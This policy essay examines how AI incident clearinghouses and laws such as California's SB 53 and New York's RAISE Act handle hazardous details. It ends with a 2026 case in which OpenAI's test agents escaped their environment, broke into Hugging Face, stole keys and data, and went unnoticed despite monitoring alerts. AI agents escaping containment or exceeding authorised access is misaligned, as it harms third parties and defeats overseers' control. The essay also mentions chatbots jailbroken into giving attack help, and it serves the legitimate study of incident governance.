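# Withholding hazardous details from public AI incident repositories

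## What an AI incident record contains and why parts of it may be withheld

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or helps cause harm, or acts outside the limits set for it. Examples include a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, a court filing full of invented citations and a chatbot helping someone plan an attack. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Healthcare, aviation and manufacturing have long gathered reports of harmful events to find their causes and prevent recurrences, as Dixon and Frase describe in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). An incident repository is an organised collection of incident records, public or restricted. A clearinghouse is a government body that receives incident reports, analyses them and decides who may see what.

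Until recently, AI incident repositories drew almost entirely on press coverage. Legislators have begun to require reports from companies as well. California, for instance, now requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain events to a state office. Company reports can include information the press didn't have, such as the full exchange between user and model or the weakness behind the failure. Some of this information is hazardous detail, meaning it would make it easier for a reader to cause similar harm. A clearinghouse has to decide how to handle it.

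How much hazardous detail a repository receives depends partly on what it counts as an incident, and published definitions differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, also includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD uses the separate term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are awkward to publish because a record of one can contain a complete working method even though nobody was harmed.

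The AI Incident Database is fairly strict about what it includes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that an event is a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, which usually excludes cases where a built-in safeguard worked. Editors also leave out most laboratory demonstrations of an attack. A clearinghouse meant to give early warning would probably include both, and would then hold more hazardous material than the public collections have had to handle.

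### The fields of a record

The OECD has produced the closest thing to an agreed list of fields. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 candidate fields from four existing schemes and cuts them to 29. Seven are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Standards bodies are building on this list. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (Garris) presents a draft international standard with 36 data elements, meant to stay compatible with the OECD's. The European standards body ETSI (2026) has published a record format on the same model.

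Most of these fields classify the incident. The rest of a record contains about nine kinds of information. These differ greatly in uplift, the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a piece of information beyond what they could do with information they could already find.

| Field | What it holds | Usual uplift |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A short account of the event | Low while it stays general; rises as it sets out steps |
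| Date | When the event began, came to light and ended | Almost none |
| System | Model, version, connected tools | Low, but higher while that version still has the flaw |
| Developer | Who built the system | Rarely any |
| Harm | Who suffered, how, how badly | Low, though it can confirm that a method works |
| Cause | What failed, and why | High if the weakness is still there, otherwise modest |
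| Prompts or method | What the user typed or did | High in misuse and security cases |
| Output | What the system produced | High if it is instructions, designs or attack code |
| Fix | What the developer changed | Usually low; higher if it shows what remains open |

These gradings are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured how much uplift each field provides. They also describe hazardous incidents, and in the great majority of incidents no field provides any uplift. For example, the prompt that produced an invented legal citation is harmless to publish, and so is the citation once the court knows it is invented.

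A hypothetical case shows which details are hazardous. A man asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas, gets past its refusals and receives a usable recipe, but the police arrest him before he acts. A record could include the month, the model, the developer, the arrest and the fact that the safeguards failed. Readers would learn a good deal from this and gain almost no ability to repeat what he did. Adding the wording that got past the refusals would let a reader use it on the same model immediately, and adding the recipe would let a reader try to make the gas without a model.

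Withholding a prompt until the developer fixes the flaw it exploits can be enough, because the prompt then loses most of its value unless it also works on other models or on downloaded copies that nobody can update. The same delay doesn't help with a hazardous recipe in the model's output, because the recipe still works after the fix and is just as dangerous.

Existing templates have room for both reproduction steps and full chat logs. Field 28 of the OECD's 29 is "steps to reproduce the incident", an optional free-text field. Supporting material is mandatory and submitters can upload files, so they could include a complete chat log there even if they leave field 28 blank. Perset and colleagues give no rule for redacting either field. ETSI's format also requires supporting material and includes a field for reproduction steps.

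A clearinghouse should still collect the details that could help someone cause harm, because investigators want those same details. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies log inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration settings so that someone independent can verify what happened. Their proposed report form also has a field for known limitations and safeguards, which could show an attacker which weaknesses to exploit. An agency that refused such material would end up with records it could not check. It is still an open question who should see the material once the agency has it.

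### Information hazards

The usual name for this kind of problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. It means a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper classifies many types of information hazard, three of which apply directly to incident records.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the specifics. For example, a physicist in the 1930s might have developed a fission bomb from the idea alone. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a possibility that is already public, which shows an attacker which of the many available facts is worth pursuing.

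The prompts and outputs in an incident record are mostly data hazards. Redaction works well for them because the rest of the record still makes sense without them. Idea hazards tend to appear in the description and the cause, where one sentence naming an unexpected route to a weapon may be all a trained chemist needs. They are harder to redact because the same sentence is often the lesson other developers should learn.

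An attention hazard arises when the record's existence draws attention to a dangerous possibility. Deleting details from the record doesn't remove this hazard, and a conspicuous black bar may well make it worse. Only withholding the whole record would help, but that would hide from the public that the event took place. This seems hard to justify when newspapers have already covered the story, and somewhat easier when the possibility is obscure and no defence exists yet.

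In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis and colleagues applied the concept to the life sciences. They argued that biology's existing security practices are poorly suited to dangerous information, and examined three disputed cases, including the bird flu experiments and a newly reported botulinum toxin. They advised scientists to anticipate the hazard before doing the work, to consider how much the information would help good actors as well as bad ones, and to disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

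The advice about anticipation mostly comes too late for a clearinghouse, because the event has already happened, but the rest of the advice still applies. In the invented case, the wording that got past the chatbot's safeguards helps an attacker, but it helps the developer more, since the developer can fix the flaw for every user at once. Telling the developer first and the public later gives the developer time to do this before the wording spreads. Sharing the recipe has no similar benefit. A few specialists need it to judge how serious the incident was, but nearly everyone else can do without it.

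Writing on AI incidents has said little about this. In a forum post that they describe as quick work by non-experts, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues state that some incident information is hazardous and should not circulate widely. They single out security or misuse threats that nobody has fixed yet. They also worry that some incidents could push AI research further along dangerous paths. This is a different concern because the danger comes from a rival laboratory reading the record, not a criminal. Redacting a prompt would do little to address it if the dangerous information is that a certain approach to training works.

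### Other reasons for a blank

Hazard is one of several reasons to withhold details. A company may want to protect trade secrets, such as the confidential instructions it gives its model. Users and victims have a claim to privacy. Lawyers may want to keep an admission away from plaintiffs. People also dislike looking careless, and this probably motivates deletions quite often, though they seldom give it as the reason.

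There is a reasonable case for protecting developers' reputations. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a 2020 report by Brundage and others, who observed that the organisation sharing an incident bears the downsides while everyone benefits. Developers will therefore stay quiet unless someone shields them from undue damage. Brundage and his colleagues proposed that a trusted neutral party collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names. The same post quotes a 2023 proposal by Shrishak for reporting near misses, with voluntary reports, no identifying information in the public version, and limited immunity from fines. These arguments for more reporting justify removing the developer's name, but they are not relevant to whether a recipe is safe to publish.

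A single deletion can serve all of these purposes. The chat log in the invented case would contain the man's personal details, the developer's confidential instructions, evidence for a lawsuit, proof that the safeguards failed, and the recipe. Blacking out the whole log would satisfy everyone who wants some part of it withheld, so an outsider could not tell whose interest led to the decision. The outsider also could not easily dispute a claim that a passage is dangerous, because checking the claim requires reading the passage.

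The type of detail withheld can help show whether a claim of hazard is sincere. Dates and developers' names give so little help to someone planning harm that calling them hazardous deserves suspicion, unless a flaw remains unfixed and the name would show attackers which system to target. Publishing the text of a dangerous recipe adds little embarrassment once a record states that the model produced one, so withholding the text is more likely to be sincere. The grounds for withholding also differ in what they require removing and how long they last. Protecting privacy may require removing more than names, since Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Hazardous details may become safe to publish after a software update, or they may never become safe.

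If an agency recorded the ground for each deletion, a court or an inspector could test each claim separately. The OECD framework does not call for this. Perset and colleagues say only that countries should share incident information "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws", which groups three grounds together and leaves it to national law to separate them.

### What public collections do now

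For each incident, the editors of the AI Incident Database write a neutral summary, usually about 500 characters long, and attach the news stories, court filings or other sources that document the incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep the full substantive text of every source, to remove only clutter such as advertisements and menus, and never to paraphrase without saying so.

The database's guide for editors has a rule on privacy. If a local story about a scam names an elderly victim whose identity adds nothing, the editor should leave the name out of the database's own tags. The guide has no rule on hazardous detail, so if a newspaper printed a dangerous prompt in full, the editor would copy it by default. Editors may depart from a default when following it would hurt a record's accuracy, readability or fairness to the evidence, but the guide does not list danger to third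 parties as a reason.

The OECD runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with far less human editing. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles, language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and another model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. As of September 2025, that methodology had no rule on harmful detail either.

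In practice the monitor's entries can be thin. One of them, the OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions*, concerns a demonstration that researchers from the Department of Homeland Security gave to Congress. They showed that models with their safety mechanisms disabled could write detailed instructions for attacks. The entry gives the event, the types of harm, the groups affected and the task the system performed, with no prompts and no outputs. It looks much as a carefully redacted record would look, although nobody appears to have redacted it; a short summary simply has no room for the dangerous part. (The monitor labels the demonstration an incident. Under the AI Incident Database's rules it would more likely fall outside.)

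Both collections can get by without a rule because they handle material that is already public, and reporters and editors have already decided what to print. Confidential reports from developers to a clearinghouse have not been through that screening. So even if the public collections have a good record, it is little evidence of how an agency would fare by copying them.

MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes ATLAS, an open catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. In October 2024 it added an AI Incident Sharing scheme, in which organisations submit incidents and a community of participants receives the data in protected and anonymised form. Because the scheme limits who receives the data and removes the submitter's identity, it can safely include more technical detail than a public web page. However, outsiders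 cannot see the shared data, and anonymity protects a company's reputation whether or not the incident is dangerous to describe.

Technical standards leave decisions about withholding to whoever runs the repository. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) names government repositories as one of three groups of users and provides an optional field for access controls, which defaults to public access if left blank. The field describes a whole resource, such as a repository, so it cannot mark a single paragraph of a record as restricted. According to Garris, the draft ISO/IEC standard does not cover the design and operation of a reporting system.

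Older fields have already had to settle these questions, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw on nine case studies from safety-critical industries for guidance on reporting incidents and sharing the reports. Governments, journals and companies have mainly used five instruments to protect dangerous details. Redaction removes specified parts of a record before its release. Tiered access gives different groups of readers different amounts of detail, with stricter checks as the risk rises. Delayed publication holds a detail back until a date or an event, such as a fix. Annual totals replace individual records with yearly counts. Classification is a formal government secrecy status that limits access to people with a security clearance and a need to know.

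## What AI reporting laws and proposals keep from the public

California and New York require AI developers to report incidents, and both states exempt these reports in full from public records laws, which let citizens request government documents. Such an exemption allows or requires an agency to refuse a request. The state offices that receive the reports therefore never have to decide which parts are hazardous when a citizen requests a report.

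Most governments have not yet decided which incident details to keep from the public. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The law makes the Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters, the clearinghouse.

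Most of the secrecy clauses are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. Subdivision (f) exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: reports of "critical safety incidents" (the law's term for the incidents it covers), developers' assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, and reports from employee whistleblowers. The exemption for incident reports also covers those filed by members of the public, who use the same reporting channel, so anyone else who asks to read one could be refused.

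California's constitution requires the legislature to justify a limit like this one. The justification, in section 6 of the act, is that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if made public. Both reasons concern danger, not trade secrets or the hope that companies will be more candid in private. The word "may" implies that some reports will contain nothing dangerous. The exemption doesn't seem to have been a prominent part of the bill. The summary for senators in California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists nine things the bill would do, including the annual report on incidents, but leaves out the exemption.

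How much the exemption hides depends on what developers put in their reports, and the law requires little. The reporting channel must cover four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require a field for prompts, outputs or causes. In the toxic gas case from the previous section, a developer could probably comply with one paragraph that contained no hazardous detail. It could also send the full chat log, which the exemption would presumably cover too.

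Under subdivision (e), the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause sets no test for when a risk is too high and doesn't mention redaction, so an official who considered the risks could comply by forwarding a complete chat log or by forwarding nothing. Officials also don't have to record their reasons, including whether they withheld a report to protect trade secrets or public safety.

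SB 53's list of recipients does not include other AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind the bill, suggested that agencies might have authority to share anonymised findings with other companies that could benefit from them. SB 53 does not expressly grant that authority. A company whose model has the same weakness as the first developer's might have to wait for the annual report to learn of it, unless that developer or a journalist disclosed it sooner.

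Subdivision (g) requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce that annual report from 1 January 2027. It must give "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor. SB 53 doesn't order its publication, but the State of California's public list of agency reports has an entry for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a space for a link, so the public will probably be able to read it.

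Anonymity will be hard to achieve with so few companies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only two publicly known developers covered by the law as of January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Even if the number has grown since, a sentence about a single cyberattack incident might identify the company to anyone who follows the news. The office could avoid this by being vaguer, but then the report would be of little use to other developers. The law doesn't say whether to favor anonymity or detail.

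As LawAI explains, SB 53 protects safety staff who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside researchers, so its whistleblower provisions don't give the public another way to learn about those concerns.

SB 53 treats the documents that developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks, differently from incident reports. Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule applies passage by passage, but its obvious weakness is that the developer decides what to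 redact and no state office automatically receives the unredacted copy. Still, someone reading a redacted framework knows that something is missing and has some idea why, whereas the public may not even know that an incident report exists.

### New York

The governor signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of California's wording, including the four items in a report and the redaction rule for published documents. The clearinghouse is a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

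The first difference is how the laws treat a report that the office shares with another government body. New York's law explicitly keeps the shared report exempt from the state's freedom of information law, while California's act has no such clause. Neither state can control what a federal agency does with a copy, because federal agencies answer requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions.

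New York's officials also have more freedom to share. They "may consider" the risks of passing a report on, whereas California's must strongly consider them. New York's act also gives reasons for sharing, such as the severity of the incident, continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. When the law passed, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* said that it went beyond California's and "expands access to critical safety incident reports". In the final text this seems to mean access for other parts of government, since the public has no right to the reports.

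An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have had developers publish a redacted safety protocol and let the Attorney General read the unredacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Someone outside the company could then have checked whether the redactions were honest.

New York's annual report starts on 1 January 2028, a year later than California's. It must contain more, including recommended changes to the law and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of these models. The table shows what different readers could obtain in each state.

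| Reader | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | No right to any incident report; probably the annual report from 2027 | No right to any incident report; the annual report from 2028, if the state publishes it |
| Researcher | The same as a citizen | The same as a citizen |
| Legislator | The annual report; full reports only if officials choose to send them | The annual report, sent to party leaders and the heads of two committees in each house's relevant areas; full reports only at the office's discretion |
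| Federal agency | Full reports, if state officials choose to send them | Full reports, if the office chooses to send them |
| Rival developer | The same as a citizen | The same as a citizen |

The researcher's row is probably the most surprising, because someone who studies how safeguards fail, and has a secure laboratory and a good reason to see the evidence, has no more right to it than anyone else. Legislators have slightly more access, but they too depend on officials for anything beyond totals, even when they want to judge how well those officials handled an incident.

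### If Congress sets a federal rule

California and New York both let their offices designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state one. In California, a developer that follows a designated federal rule counts as complying with state law, even if that rule doesn't require it to tell the state anything. California's annual report covers only incidents that its own office has reviewed, so it could contain very little. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that New York avoids this gap by requiring developers that use a federal standard to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities.

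Earlier federal bills were more modest than either state's law. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes two from 2024, one from Senators Warner and Tillis and one from Representative Ross. The bills proposed creating or exploring voluntary reporting systems at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim knew of no federal mandate in force.

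The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 could serve as a model for secrecy clauses in AI laws. It exempts companies' reports of cyberattacks from the Freedom of Information Act and keeps them out of evidence in court. An AI law with the same protections would shield developers more than SB 53 does, because SB 53 has no clause on the use of reports in lawsuits.

### The European Union

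Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators and others who apply the Act to keep information confidential to protect certain interests, whereas the American states exempt a type of document from disclosure. The protected interests are trade secrets and other intellectual property, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings.

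In principle, this leaves room for partial release. A citizen can ask the Commission for a document under the EU's general rules on access. The Commission can refuse on grounds such as public security and commercial interests, but it must release any part to which no ground applies. In practice, the exception for investigations could cover most of a recent incident report. The duty to delete data may also prevent later release, because a record that is too dangerous to publish this year might be safe in five years but could have been deleted by then.

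The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out more detailed commitments, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries of both where this is necessary to assess or reduce such risks, removing anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Officials can therefore compare the public version with the full one, which California's redaction rule doesn't guarantee.

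The commitment to publish summaries doesn't cover incident reports, which go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under the Code, these reports contain much more than California's four items. They include the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, with the inputs, the outputs and how anyone got around the safeguards. Those fields have the highest uplift, so European officials have a better reason than Californian ones to keep a complete report secret. They would also have more to put in a useful public summary if the Code required one.

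### Proposals for sharing sensitive reports

Researchers who design reporting systems have mostly asked which officials, companies and experts should see a report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* gives the fullest answer. The paper is by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind. It sorts information into three categories, none of which would go to the general public. Details of how a developer builds and deploys its models would go only to government. Information about risks and harms, including incidents and near misses, would go to government, other participating developers and independent experts, as would information about safeguards.

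Under the framework, government would receive reports that name the developer. Rival developers and outside experts could receive versions without the name where the information might damage a company's reputation, although Kolt and colleagues admit that readers could sometimes work out which company was involved. A developer could also send evidence of especially dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies, for example to a biosecurity agency but not a communications regulator.

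The reduced report omits commercially sensitive details more than hazardous ones. It would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. In the toxic gas case, rival developers would learn how the man misused the chatbot but not how its maker had trained it. This makes sense if the purpose is to help competitors fix a shared weakness without revealing business secrets, but it would not keep the recipe from a competitor's employee who wanted it.

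Kolt and colleagues list information hazards among the challenges for their scheme, including misuse by the people who are supposed to receive the reports. They expect government bodies and independent experts to have strong information security. Developers, however, qualify to receive reports by contributing their own. This is a sensible incentive to take part, but it doesn't test whether a company can keep the reports confidential.

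Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system in which fewer people would see the full report. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would send a government agency a short account of the events, their effects and the developer's response. To find the cause, the agency could then demand documents and access to the model, including some of its internal workings.

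Under this proposal, once the agency knows the cause of an incident, it can require all relevant companies to change their safety procedures. This lets the agency pass on a lesson without sharing the report that led to it, although an order to block a particular method of attack reveals that the method exists. During an emergency, the agency would also coordinate with other agencies and private companies, such as electricity suppliers, which would presumably learn what they needed to contain the harm.

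The three phases of Ortega's scheme involve developers and the agency but include no step for telling the public. This is a little odd, because the scheme is partly modeled on civil aviation and nuclear power, where American agencies publish a great deal. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident investigations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts most notices of events at power plants. An AI agency could do the same and still withhold the method of an attack.

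*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien and colleagues (2024), covers an earlier stage, when someone discovers that a model can do something with both protective and harmful uses. The finder reports the evidence to a central coordinator, which passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, to give them as much time as possible. The coordinator receives every report, but each defender sees only what the coordinator forwards. The process ends with the defenders, which leaves open what a clearinghouse should publish afterwards.

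Bommasani and colleagues come closest to proposing a rule for what to make public. They argue that developers can publish general details about a model's risks without harming security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. Specific vulnerabilities, they say, should be disclosed first to those who can fix them and more broadly later. They add that security through obscurity will not work for AI, but accept that agencies can keep incident reports confidential to protect proprietary information. Still, their distinction between general and specific details would work within a single report, and the legislature didn't apply it there.

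### Whether to exempt whole reports

Supporters of a blanket exemption usually argue that companies will report more candidly if outsiders can't read their reports. Wei and Heim bring together much of the evidence. Individuals and companies commonly name fear of liability as a top reason for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Firms that fear lawsuits may also deliberately write less down.

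This is decent evidence for shielding reports from lawsuits, but California's SB 53 blocks only records requests. It has no clause on discovery, so someone suing a developer could still try to obtain the report. The physicians were also predicting their own behaviour, and they were individuals worried about their careers, so a large company with a legal department might respond quite differently.

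Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. The regulator mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Pilots and air traffic controllers have evidently kept reporting even though the public can read their anonymized accounts.

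The comparison is limited because removing an AI developer's name does very little to hide its identity, whereas a pilot is one of many thousands. Confidential reporting has also not worked everywhere. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

The candour argument is also weaker for a mandatory system, because the state can penalise developers that don't report. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as IRMI notes. Developers can still choose how much to say beyond the four required items, and the exemption may well help there. An engineer deciding whether to attach a chat log would reasonably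 want to know that a journalist can't request it. That is a good reason to keep the chat log confidential, but there is little reason to withhold the date, which developers have to report anyway.

In some ways, a better argument for the blanket exemption is that officials make mistakes. Deciding which sentences in a report would help an attacker takes expertise in chemistry, biology or computer security, and nobody can recall a document after its release. LawAI warns that California's agencies still need access to specialists who can evaluate these incidents. Under a blanket exemption, an office without such specialists can at least avoid releasing hazardous details by mistake.

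But California's office has to make similar judgements anyway. It must weigh public safety before forwarding a report, and it must remove dangerous information from its annual report. California agencies also do this kind of work for ordinary records requests, since they must normally release whatever remains of a document after removing the exempt parts. If the office lacks the expertise to redact a short statement, it probably also lacks the expertise to write a safe and informative annual report.

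A narrower exemption would probably need to cover little of the four required items. The date and the answer about internal use are almost useless to an attacker. The reason an incident qualifies is usually a broad category, such as loss of control of a model. The short statement could be hazardous if it named an unexpected method, but the office could redact it. Even a harmless-looking category might be worth withholding for a while, for instance if publishing it would alert a thief that investigators had noticed a break-in. That reason no longer applies once the investigation ends, but SB 53's exemption has no end date.

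Blanket secrecy also protects the agency. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that might reflect badly on them. An agency that can refuse every request to see a report can also hide that it received a warning and did nothing.

The evidence supports strong protection for voluntary reports, since a developer can decline to file one, and for attachments that go beyond what the law requires. It doesn't support withholding every mandatory report in full and permanently. Wei and Heim observe that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require different designs, and they suggest that pursuing both may take separate systems. California could do something similar with its existing rules by keeping the exemption for voluntary reports and attachments, and applying the redaction rule for published safety frameworks to the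 four required items. The office, rather than the developer, would make the redactions and state the reason for each.

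## Two public reports from 2026: the Hugging Face break-in and the GAO attack-planning tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got access keys and copied private code and data before Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators all chose to publish accounts of the break-in, and each had to decide what to leave out.

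The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) made similar choices in a report it released in November, after its staff got four popular chatbots to help plan attacks. A clearinghouse would receive much the same kinds of material.

### What the two companies published

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first, on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. The report outlined how the attackers got in, what the company had repaired and what users should do to protect their accounts. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not yet know which AI model was behind it. It had already closed the weaknesses that let the agents in, so describing them did little to help anyone repeat the attack on Hugging Face.

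In late July the company released a far more detailed 23-page timeline. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, wrote that it doubled as a crash course in modern security methods. Attackers can learn from such a course too, so the timeline probably contained a good deal of high-uplift material. Hugging Face said that it released the details "because the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. That is defensible once the victim has fixed its own systems, because other companies need to know what to defend against, but it is hard to measure how much attackers learned from the timeline.

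OpenAI shared less at first. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and that they had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The announcement didn't name the software, though OpenAI had already told its maker about the flaw. A week later OpenAI identified the software as Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages. By then, Willison noted, the maker's release notes listed eight flaws.

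OpenAI didn't explain why it waited to name Artifactory. It probably wanted to protect other organisations that use the software, which is a good reason to wait. An attacker who knew where to look might have found the flaw before those organisations could update.

OpenAI said it was waiting to release most other details because it had not finished investigating. When Hugging Face published its 23-page document, OpenAI's own update had seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026), although OpenAI had also contributed to the longer document. Meanwhile, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was calling for OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

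OpenAI published its full 37-page technical report on 26 August. It describes the attack stage by stage, almost entirely in prose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's report left out code, the prompt its researchers had given the agents, and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference that month. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt. Since the company had already shown the messages in public, it is unlikely to have left them out because they were dangerous.

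The most useful part of OpenAI's report for outsiders was probably its list of missed warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and told the software's maker about a flaw, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't realise this until 20 July. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

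These dates and decisions would hardly help an attacker, and are among the most embarrassing facts in the report. At least in this case, OpenAI could explain much of what went wrong inside the company without publishing a working attack method. Readers still have to trust that OpenAI listed all the warnings it missed.

### What the outside investigators could publish

OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

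OpenAI agreed to let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. METR's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), marks deletions in the text and often gives the reason, usually intellectual property. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR paraphrased others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations. OpenAI also had METR remove part of a name that one agent had made up for itself.

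The table sets out the main details that the public received only in part.

| Detail | What the public received | Reason given for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed third-party software | Its name, a week after OpenAI first mentioned the flaw | None stated; probably to give the maker time for a fix |
| Agents' reasoning | Thirty verbatim extracts, plus paraphrases | Intellectual property |
| The main AI model | A general description, without a name | Intellectual property, for some facts about its training and use |
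| Size of the transcripts | A rough description | Intellectual property |
| Prompt given to the agents | METR's summary of the instructions | None stated |
| Other services the agents used | Some names; one appears only as "Organization 1" | METR left out services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident |

Protecting intellectual property is a real interest, but it has little to do with whether a passage would help an attacker. Hugging Face had already published much of the hazardous material by the time METR's report came out, so there may have been little dangerous material left to withhold. A reader who saw only the blanks might easily have assumed they hid dangerous details.

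METR's report also opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. If OpenAI had deleted something important and refused to let METR describe the deletion, METR would have said so in the statement. A clearinghouse could easily copy this practice, which lets readers know whether to distrust a conclusion without revealing what is missing.

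The statement depends on the investigators' willingness to use it. METR acknowledged that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. An agency with legal powers to demand evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

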